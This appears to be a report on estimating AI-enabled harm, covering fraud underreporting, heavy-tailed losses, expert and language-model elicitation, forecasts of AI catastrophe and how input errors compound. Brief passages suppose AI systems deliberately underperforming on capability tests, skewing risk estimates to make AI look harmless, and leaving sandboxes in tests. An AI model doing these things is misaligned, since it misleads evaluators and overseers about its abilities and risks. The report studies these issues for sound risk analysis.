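Few studies measure how much goes unreported. Research that the US Federal Trade Commission quoted in 2026 suggests that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. The surveys behind this figure date from 2005 to 2017 and were not about AI. If the figure still holds, there are about 21 victims for every complaint.

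It is also unclear which cases involve AI. Mengesha and colleagues report that the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of these, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI. But about 62,000 complaints, with losses of $7.28 billion, were about a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated images, video or voices.

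The loss from AI-enabled investment fraud could therefore be $632 million, or more than 11 times that amount, depending on which group the analyst counts. The lower figure omits victims who never noticed that a voice was artificial. The higher one includes scams of the right type in which the criminals may not have used AI. Corrected for unreported cases, the number of victims could be between about 92,000 and 1.3 million.

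Companies seldom report incidents involving their own AI systems. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. All of these incidents were already public, so the figure doesn't measure what share of incidents stays hidden.

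When two databases overlap, an analyst can estimate how many cases are missing from both. Suppose one contains 100 cases of some harm, another contains 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 60% of the cases in the first. If it also contains 60% of all cases, there are 250 in total, compared with 190 in the two databases combined. Epidemiologists use this method to correct counts of disease. But it assumes that the databases collect cases independently. The AIID and the OECD monitor draw on much of the same news, so a case in one is more likely to be in the other, and the method would give too low a total.

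### Evidence tiers and the uncertainty factor

Mengesha and colleagues grade each estimate of harm or exposure by the evidence behind it.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports for driverless cars |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Chatbot conversations about self-harm |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after an error in facial recognition |
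| 4 | Give no estimate | Any quantity whose plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or on which experts cannot agree |

The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, u. The true value should have a 95% probability of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. For example, an estimate of 4 million with a u of 2 gives a range of 2 million to 8 million.

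In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues combine data on chatbot use with figures from OpenAI on how often users show signs of suicidal intent. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

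To compare the two shares, the analyst has to combine four uncertain numbers. Mengesha and colleagues chose a u of 2 for each estimate of harm and 1.5 for each estimate of exposure. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty factor for the change in the share is

exp(√(2 × (ln 2)² + 2 × (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 3.1

The best estimate is that the share fell to 0.56 of its 2024 level. This estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3.1 in either direction, which gives a range from 0.18 to 1.7, so the share could have risen by up to 70%. The paper's simulation gives a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. The remaining 32% covers cases too uncertain to classify.

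Using the AIID alone would have given a very different result. A language model counted the cases of harm in the matching AIID entries, and the total rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because two of the new entries each covered a large group of cases. Mengesha and colleagues use such counts only as a lower limit on the true harm.

The weak point of this method is that the analyst chooses u by judgement. The calculation also treats errors in the two years as independent. If OpenAI's figures misrepresent other chatbots by the same proportion in both years, the error cancels and the range is too wide. If companies changed how they detect such conversations, the comparison is biased and the range may be too narrow.

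### Baselines from crime records

Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. They looked at annual reports by the telecommunications company Verizon, which gathers data from investigators, insurers and police. Confirmed breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 in the year ending in October 2024 to 50 in the year ending in October 2025, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall may only reflect a change in who supplied data to Verizon, and most of the sector's breaches were at companies of unknown size.

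Successful breaches made up 87% of the recorded incidents at large financial companies in the first year and 96% in the second. These companies probably deal with most failed attacks internally. Murray and colleagues had the same problem of incomplete reporting with the baselines for the SaferAI cyber models. Attackers mostly reveal their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation and cannot report attacks they never detect.

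The effect on a baseline can be large. In the ransomware example, 1,000 attempts a year lead to 40 successes. If the records include half of the successes but only 1% of the failures, they contain 20 successes and about 10 failures, which suggests a success rate of 67% instead of 4%. An analyst who applied this rate to the true number of attempts would expect 670 successes, about 17 times too many. Taking the number of attempts from the records as well would give 20 successes, half the true number. Mixing sources can therefore produce a larger error than relying on a single incomplete one.

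Murray and colleagues also found widely different values for the same statistic, because published figures are often simplified or rest on unstated assumptions. Where recent data was scarce, they used figures from several earlier years, although criminals change their methods. The Cl0p gang, for example, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. To allow for such problems, the team widened its ranges and had an expert review each baseline. They concede that a reviewer who starts from finished numbers may stay too close to them.

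Older data is useful as a baseline because much of it dates from before criminals widely used AI. Data on attacks without AI is getting harder to find, as Jackson and colleagues expected. Mengesha and colleagues already assume that practically all sophisticated attacks on the financial sector involve some use of AI. But an uplift estimated from an old baseline also includes the effects of every other change since then. For example, if damage rose from $10 million to $20 million, the apparent uplift from AI is $10 million. If higher ransoms alone would have raised damage to $15 million, the true uplift is only $5 million.

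Loss of control has no comparable baseline, and the absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence of how often they occur. As with tests that find no failures, three years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about one a year, at 95% confidence. This calculation also assumes that the AI systems stayed the same, but developers have replaced them several times. The closest substitutes for a baseline are assessment results, such as the share of test scenarios in which an AI system left its sandbox, rather than data on real-world incidents.

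### Heavy-tailed damage

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. Suppose that successful attacks cost at least $100,000 and that α is 1.1. Half of them then cost less than about $190,000, but the mean is $1.1 million.

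| Size of loss | Share of successful attacks | Share of expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | 7.9% | 79% |
| Over $10 million | 0.63% | 63% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.004% | 40% |

With 40 successful attacks a year, a loss of more than $1 billion would occur about once in 630 years, yet such losses make up 40% of the expected yearly damage. Ten years of complete records would have only a 1.6% chance of containing one, so an analyst who averaged those records would almost certainly underestimate the expected damage. If the analyst estimated α instead, a small error would greatly change the mean, which would be about $430,000 instead of $1.1 million with an α of 1.3. Real losses have an upper limit, which the formula does not include, but that limit may be very high for attacks on large financial systems.

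Expert estimates can be wrong in the same way as the records. An expert who considered only attacks costing less than $10 million would estimate the average at about $400,000, and even a range reaching twice that amount would not include the true mean. A correct range around the mean would still not show that a single attack could cost $1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to judge extreme losses intuitively. They suggest modelling the tail separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a certain amount.

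### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. The theft was nearly three quarters as large as the combined losses in all 73,000 investment-fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025. Adding it to those complaints as one more case would raise the average loss from about $118,000 to $205,000.

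AI's contribution is disputed. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

An incident database that accepts any harm in which an AI system is implicated could list the whole $6.3 billion. To measure uplift, an analyst would have to estimate the chance that the theft would have succeeded without the tool. If that chance was 80%, AI accounts for 20% of the loss, or about $1.3 billion. No database records this probability. The hijacking would not count as uplift in the SaferAI cyber models, which estimate what attackers gain by using AI, because the hijacked tool belonged to the victim.

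### Pricing events with little history

Insurers have the same problem because they usually set prices from past losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that they lack data on the frequency and severity of losses from AI. More records would help only with risks that have already appeared. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that analysts invent and refine catastrophic scenarios before estimating what they would cost.

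The US government already has insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack each year. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes this exercise, which is part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Under the program, the government shares extreme losses with private insurers. The Treasury writes a detailed scenario, and insurers calculate what they would pay under their existing policies, then divide the total between themselves and the government. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond.

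In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reports estimated insured losses of $14.6 billion, 88% of them from the cyber attack. The government would pay about $4.85 billion.

This method uses information that insurers have, such as which buildings and businesses they cover and on what terms, in place of missing loss records. It could supply one term of the risk equation, the harm per success, but the result depends on the scenario. The Treasury assumed that the provider would restore service within a week, and a longer outage would presumably cost more. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The program has never paid a claim, so no real attack has tested the estimates.

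An insurer also needs a probability. If the Virginia attack has a 1% chance each year, the expected insured loss is $146 million a year, but if the chance is 0.01%, the loss falls to $1.46 million. The exercise does not help an insurer choose between these probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues still recommend a similar program for AI, partly because the existing one costs only $4 million to $7 million a year and working through a scenario can reveal precautions worth taking now.

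### What reporting laws will add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that both laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In the Pareto example, only one successful attack in 25,000 would cause that much damage.

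The reports could be most useful for loss of control, where analysts have hardly any records. They will add little on ordinary cybercrime, because these laws require reports from AI developers, not from victims such as companies hit by ransomware. Neither law requires the reports to be public, so outside analysts may not be able to use them. To calculate a rate, analysts who do see them will also need to know how many AI systems were in use and for how long. The first reports from New York will raise the number of known incidents even if AI systems have become no more dangerous.

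## Expert and machine judgement as an input

Even complete incident records would describe only past attacks. To estimate how many ransomware gangs will be active once they have a stronger AI system, an analyst has to ask experts or ask an AI system instead. Murray and colleagues did both for the SaferAI cyber models.

### The IDEA protocol

An expert who answers alone may misread the question or overlook something a colleague knows, but an open meeting tends to favour whoever speaks first or most confidently. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to reduce both problems. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers.

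SaferAI used a modified version, the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes its main steps:

1. The organiser recruits a diverse group of experts.
2. The experts study the questions, clarify what they mean, and answer them privately.
3. Each expert sees how their answers compare with the others', and the group discusses the differences with a facilitator.
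4. Each expert privately gives a second answer.
5. The organiser combines the second answers mathematically.

For every quantity, an expert answers four questions. In the ransomware example, they might concern the chance that a gang already inside a network manages to lock the files:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

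The extremes come first so that experts consider them before settling on a number. The last question, about confidence, matters because two experts can give the same range without being equally sure of it. Suppose both answer 0.2 to 0.4, with a best guess of 0.3, but one is 90% confident in the range and the other only 60%. If the analyst represents both opinions with a bell curve, the less confident expert's 90% range is about 0.1 to 0.5, twice as wide as the other's.

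Murray and colleagues, who had already used the protocol in their pilot on malware, explain that the discussion should clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, rather than produce agreement. In the pilot, experts had seven and a half minutes to answer each question, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Some misunderstandings remained, and the team later excluded the answers of two experts after learning that both had misinterpreted the question.

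The pilot's experts worked in two groups with the same material. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, calculate that the groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The pilot attributed an uplift of only 5 to 10 points to the AI systems of the time, so the choice of experts could matter more than the effect they were estimating.

### Weighting the experts

The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to weight them equally, as the SaferAI cyber models do. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed an alternative that first tests the experts on questions whose answers the organiser knows.

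For each test question, experts give a median and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. If their ranges are accurate, 5% of the true answers will fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. Cooke's method measures the departure from this pattern with

2 × N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four bands, and pᵢ is the share that should have. The expert's calibration score is the approximate probability that someone with accurate ranges would depart from the pattern at least this far by chance. The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and the product determines the expert's weight.

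Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten test questions under Cooke's method. All ten true answers fall inside Anna's ranges, five on each side of her medians, which gives her a calibration score of 0.55. Four fall outside Ben's ranges, two on each side, and the other six split evenly around his medians, which gives him a score of 0.10. If their ranges are equally narrow, Anna gets 84% of the weight. If she expects 20 ransomware gangs and he expects 100, equal weighting gives a combined estimate of 60, while Cooke's method gives about 32.

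Suitable test questions are hard to find. Questions about last year's ransomware losses would show which experts know the crime statistics, but perhaps not which of them can judge how a new AI system will change crime. With only ten questions, luck also has a large effect on the scores.

Weighting experts' estimates also does not always change the result. In a 2019 study, 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. With strong warming, the equally weighted median for 2050 was about 120 millimetres, and Lorenz and Fritz report that the published median, which used Cooke's weights, was close to that. This is only one case, from a field with far more measurements than AI-assisted crime.

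### Nine experts on one scenario

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated the effect of AI in a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI puts the cost of this exercise at about $10,000 and its length at eight weeks. At that rate, covering all nine scenarios would cost about $90,000 and take 72 weeks if they were done one after another. By then, developers would have released several new generations of AI systems.

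The experts made their estimates alone, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record), and then made their estimates again. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that, by one measure, the spread of the experts' estimates fell by about a quarter between the two rounds. The estimates may have converged because the experts shared evidence or because they did not want to stand out.

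Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was further from the group's average. They could not check whether the ranges were accurate because nobody knows the true values. An expert who disagrees with eight colleagues and has no better information than they do has some reason to be less certain. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38.

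An expert with a correlation of 0.08 was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing with it. The expert may have been overconfident, or may have known something the others did not. A high correlation does not prove good judgement, because hard questions can produce both wide ranges and large disagreements, and because the whole group could be wrong.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

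A few high answers can then dominate the result. The baseline was 10 gangs. For an AI system that could solve the hardest of the benchmark tasks, the experts' first answers averaged 52, but the median of their second answers was 30. Expected damage depends on the mean, not the median. In the results for total damage, the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, so reporting the median would have given a much lower figure.

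Some answers were probably mistakes. One expert gave a value only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Because the nine experts are weighted equally, each expert determines a ninth of the simulated values.

### Language models as estimators

For all nine scenarios, SaferAI also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The team gave it the baseline and asked it to break the benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied, and then give a final answer. A second round made little difference in early trials, so the team used only one round.

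In the scenario that the human experts also assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than theirs, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each 30% lower, the total would be 66% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the language model's.

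Murray and colleagues think the language model may systematically underestimate risk, but its answers resemble those of the more cautious human experts, and nobody can yet tell which group is closer to the truth. However, some of its answers were inconsistent, predicting less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task even though the instructions stated that this system could solve all the easier ones too.

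The five simulated experts also agreed more than the human experts did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same AI system. Lorenz and Fritz found that changing the simulated expert's background moved first-round estimates by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while changing the AI system moved them by 4.8. After a discussion round, the differences between backgrounds shrank to 0.5 points, but those between AI systems were still 4.4. Five experts simulated by one AI system therefore provide much less variety than five people or five different AI systems.

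Narrow ranges also partly explain why the estimated risk fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. Where the language model estimated little benefit from AI, it often replaced a lopsided baseline range with a narrower, more symmetrical one, which lowered the mean. In the earlier PERT distribution example, the mean fell by a fifth.

If the means of all four kinds of risk factor fell by a fifth in this way, the estimated risk would drop to 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the baseline. AI would then have to make attacks 2.4 times as damaging overall to return the estimate to the baseline. All four means fell in the espionage scenario. In three other scenarios, the same effect lowered some factors but the total risk still rose, so those estimated increases are probably too small. Analysts could avoid the problem by asking how many times larger AI would make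 each factor, then multiplying the whole baseline distribution by the answer.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with two other AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also co-wrote the original study.) The run with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11. Both systems came close to the human medians for probabilities but differed widely on quantities. The following medians assume that gangs use an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

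| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (product of the two) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

An analyst who used Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5.1 would expect almost 19 times as many attacks. Both systems' written reasons included the same limits on growth, such as police action and a saturated market, so those reasons did not explain the gap.

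Lorenz and Fritz did find the cause of one discrepancy, in the estimates of ransom size. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of that, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz stated explicitly that the question concerned only victims who pay, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. The mistake could have been serious, because an analyst who multiplied $165,000 by the 30% payment rate again would have put the average ransom at only about $50,000.

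The discussion round had made this error worse. One simulated expert on the Opus panel had first answered $575,000, based on the intended reading of the question. After receiving the other answers, which were much lower, it reduced its estimate to $275,000, which fits neither interpretation. Human experts can yield to a majority in the same way, but with AI systems a researcher can read the reasoning, correct the question and rerun the whole study within minutes.

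### AI systems as judges of AI risk

The SaferAI study used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to define the best AI performance of the time, and also used the model to estimate how much damage criminals could do with an AI system of that ability. Any error in the model's judgement of how useful such a system would be to criminals would directly affect the results. The main safeguard was a check for implausible values by a single cybersecurity expert.

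Even the human experts' estimates depended partly on AI. A language model ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty. In the earlier pilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped write the task descriptions for the experts, and one of Cybench's creators then checked the descriptions. An AI system that misunderstood a task could therefore mislead the experts whose answers are supposed to check AI estimates.

An AI system might also deliberately give low estimates to make AI look harmless, but the results so far do not show this pattern. For the number of gangs, GPT-5.1 was close to the human median, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave almost six times as many. This does not make either system a reliable judge. AI systems and human experts learn from much of the same public text, including security reports, so agreement between the systems and the experts may only reflect shared sources.

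One way to avoid this circularity is to test the estimators on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz removed one AI system's result at a time from the published scores on three hacking benchmarks and asked GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 to estimate it from the remaining results. The estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while using the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The ranges the models gave were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

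Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI system had produced the missing result. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the estimates became little better than noise on two of the three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest errors were for systems that outperformed all the others on the list. This weakness is worrying because analysts most need estimates for systems that are more capable than any before them.

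The test also doesn't cover the harder part of the task. It shows that a language model can predict how an AI system will score on a benchmark, but estimating risk requires predicting what that score implies for crime, and there are hardly any known answers to check those predictions against.

### Asking about each step or about total damage

Each of these estimates covers a single risk factor, and the analyst then multiplies them. In the comments on SaferAI's LessWrong post about the project, a reader named Fabien questioned whether this is worth the effort. Fabien suggested instead showing experts a new AI system, telling them everything known about what it can do, and asking how much damage it will cause in a year. Jakub Krys replied for SaferAI.

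Fabien's main argument was that an expert considering total damage can account for effects that the steps leave out. If attacks become more profitable, many more criminals may attempt them. If losses grow, companies may spend more on defence, and governments may intervene. Criminals may also run out of the easiest victims.

These effects can be large. In the invented ransomware example, AI raised the chance of a successful attack from 4% to 9% and the number of attackers from 100 to 120. If the number of attackers instead grew in proportion to the chance of success, there would be 225 of them, and the yearly damage would be about $73 million rather than $38.9 million. If companies responded by improving their defences until attackers broke in no more often than before, the yearly damage would fall from $38.9 million to about $32 million.

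Krys agreed that the SaferAI cyber models do not capture such effects well, and said that their biggest drawback is probably that they are static. But he doubted that experts would do better if they had to work out all these effects in their heads. In SaferAI's workshops, experts said that narrow questions were easier to think about. A standard textbook on expert judgement also cites three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, in which breaking a question down led to better estimates. Krys acknowledged that these studies are old and may not apply to this kind of risk model.

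Krys also considered it an advantage that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Fabien objected that experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree with the organiser's formula for connecting the steps, so multiplying the agreed values would hide most of the uncertainty. Krys replied that experts who disagree about the total may instead have different attacks in mind. SaferAI's experts often interpreted even narrow questions differently, and a question about total damage leaves much more room for this.

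Estimates for each step show where the risk comes from, so a company can decide which defences to strengthen and a test designer can see which abilities to measure. A single figure for total damage doesn't show this, although experts can explain in words how they arrived at it. Krys was unsure whether estimating each step also makes the total more accurate, because the accuracy gained by asking narrower questions might be lost when the answers are multiplied together.

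*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey that took a middle course. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters about a whole outcome, a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, but linked the question to AI test results. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI systems had reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

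That is a fivefold increase, while Righetti obtained a sevenfold increase by multiplying separate factors. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, because the two studies assumed different test results and defined the epidemic differently.

To settle the dispute, researchers could randomly split a pool of experts into two groups and give both the same description of an AI system. One group would estimate each step and the other the total damage, and the researchers would later compare both results with the recorded losses. They would have to repeat this for several types of attack, since one method could be more accurate in a single comparison by luck. SaferAI plans to use both approaches and adjust its step-by-step estimates based on the totals. According to Krys, it has not yet done so because it lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

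### Forecasts of whole outcomes

Some forecasters already ask about totals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its expert panel from May and June 2026. One question was about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Such forecasts could be used to check a step-by-step estimate. But the FBI's total covers every type of cybercrime, and the $24 billion difference between the forecasts is the predicted effect of rapid rather than slow AI progress, not AI's total effect.

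For loss of control and other unprecedented disasters, forecasts of the whole outcome are often the only numbers available. The panel's headline question concerns a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. At today's population, that would be over 800 million deaths. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

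Such figures depend heavily on how the event is defined. When the panel considered an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert's probability by 2050 was 62%, about 30 times as high. A headline that mentions only "AI catastrophe" could refer to either figure.

Small differences in wording also matter. In an earlier survey, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would eventually describe AI progress by 2030 as rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability. It corrected its report after criticism from readers, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel. The expected share differs from a probability because if every expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23% even if nobody thought that most of the panel would choose it.

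In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the four systems with the highest scores on an index of general AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The dashboard shows the unweighted median of their answers. Its question about an AI catastrophe is similar but not identical to the panel's.

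| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI systems' figure for 2050 is three times the experts' figure, but in SaferAI's study the language model gave lower estimates than the human experts. An analyst therefore cannot correct for bias by always adjusting AI estimates in the same direction.

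AIRO's median also doesn't show how much the four systems' forecasts differed. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Since the median of four values is the average of the middle two, the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore far below the rest and close to those of the human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four, so the systems may share more errors than four independent forecasters would.

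Neither the panel nor AIRO can rely on past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened. The experts draw on their general knowledge and descriptions of how AI might develop. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, or whether smaller disasters would first lead governments to take precautions. These arguments are about how the world would respond, which hacking benchmarks and laboratory trials do not measure.

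The AI systems combine what they learned in training with recent information, and the institute can request new forecasts whenever something important happens. The institute bases its confidence in the systems partly on their record on questions with known outcomes, where the best system matched superforecasters in July 2026. The systems' forecasts imply that most of the danger lies some years ahead. They put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% for the first 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, an average of about 0.11% a year.

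AIRO also links its forecasts to AI capability. Each system predicted the highest score on the capability index six months ahead, then forecast the risk assuming that the score would reach the 75th percentile of its prediction. This assumption raised the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. The choice of forecaster can make a bigger difference, since GPT-6 Astra's probability for 2050 was five times that of Opus 5.

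## How input errors add up in the final estimate

Test scores, incident records and expert judgements all contain errors, and a risk model multiplies the quantities estimated from them. The error in the result depends on the size of each input error and on whether the errors tend to be in the same direction.

### Independent and shared errors

In the ransomware example with AI, six factors multiply to an estimated $38.9 million a year. Suppose each factor has an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning there is a 95% probability that its true value lies between half and twice the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, each factor's range extends ln 2, or 0.69, to either side of its estimate. Multiplication becomes addition on this scale, so the error in the total is the sum of the six errors.

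If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Their variances add, which gives the total an uncertainty factor of

exp(√(6 × (ln 2)²)) = exp(1.70) ≈ 5.5

The damage would then lie between about $7 million and $212 million a year. If all six errors have the same cause and the same relative size, nothing cancels and the widths themselves add:

exp(6 × ln 2) = 2⁶ = 64

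The range now runs from about $0.6 million to $2.5 billion.

Both calculations are approximations, because they assume that errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The assumption fails for probabilities at the upper end, because they cannot exceed 1. The 0.6 chance of breaking in can grow only 1.67-fold, so with fully shared errors the upper limit is really about 53 times the estimate.

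Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the errors in any two factors have a correlation of ρ on the logarithmic scale, the uncertainty factor is

exp(ln 2 × √(6 + 30 × ρ))

A correlation of 0.2 between the input errors gives an uncertainty factor of 11, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 24. Even a weak correlation doubles the factor an analyst would calculate by assuming the errors are independent.

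Shared errors can also change the average. In the earlier example of two experts, the one who expected more attackers also expected more attempts from each, so the average was 2,500 attempts a year, whereas multiplying the two means gives 2,250. An analyst who multiplies correct means can therefore get the wrong expected damage.

### When every error points the same way

Suppose that the tests behind the three step probabilities make each of them a fifth too low. The true chances are then 0.75, 0.625 and 0.375 instead of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the true risk is

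1 / 0.8³ ≈ 1.95

times the estimate, or $75.9 million a year. The estimate of uplift is even further off. The $10 million baseline does not depend on the tests, so the true uplift is $65.9 million instead of $28.9 million, or 2.3 times as much.

More data of the same kind would make this error harder to notice. If larger tests and more records reduced the random uncertainty in each of the six factors to 10%, the range for the total would shrink to between $31 million and $49 million, which excludes the true value.

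### Under-elicitation as a common cause

Inaccurate test scores could affect all nine of the SaferAI cyber models at once. Murray and colleagues warn that their results assume the scores are accurate. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its scores will tend to be too low. Murray and colleagues call under-elicitation a "massive common cause of underestimation". They expect that an explicit parameter for it would have more influence than any other, but the published calculations do not include one.

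An error in this direction is plausible, since Jackson and colleagues observe that tests often underestimate what AI can do for determined attackers who combine it with their existing tools. Whether under-elicitation outweighs the other errors depends on how many factors it affects. In the example above it affected three factors and roughly doubled the risk, which is less than the effect of a fourfold error in the number of gangs. But in the SaferAI cyber models, benchmark scores also determine the number of gangs, their attempts and the damage. If under-elicitation made all six factors a fifth too low, the true risk would be 3.8 times the estimate, and every other scenario based on the same scores would have a similar error.

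A Bayesian network can represent under-elicitation as a shared node. In the SaferAI cyber models, each benchmark score is a variable with no incoming arrows, and its state is the hardest task the AI system can solve. Murray and colleagues note that an analyst can fix this state or spread the probability over several states to reflect uncertainty about the system's ability. The analyst could add one variable, "the tests missed part of the system's ability", with arrows to both benchmarks. If this variable is true, the network shifts probability towards harder tasks, and every factor that depends on either benchmark changes too.

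The invented example shows the effect without using benchmarks. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tests missed enough to make a step's probability a fifth too low. The analyst could give each of the three steps a separate 30% chance of this error, or link all three to one shared node.

| | Separate errors | One shared node |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | $48.3 million | $50.0 million |
| Chance that no step is underestimated | 34% | 70% |
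| Chance that all three are, with damage of $75.9 million | 2.7% | 30% |

The expected damage barely differs, but the worst case is 11 times as likely with the shared node. The chance that under-elicitation affects all nine scenarios would be about one in 51,000 if the errors were separate, compared with 30% if they share a cause. Adding scenarios therefore does little to average out this error.

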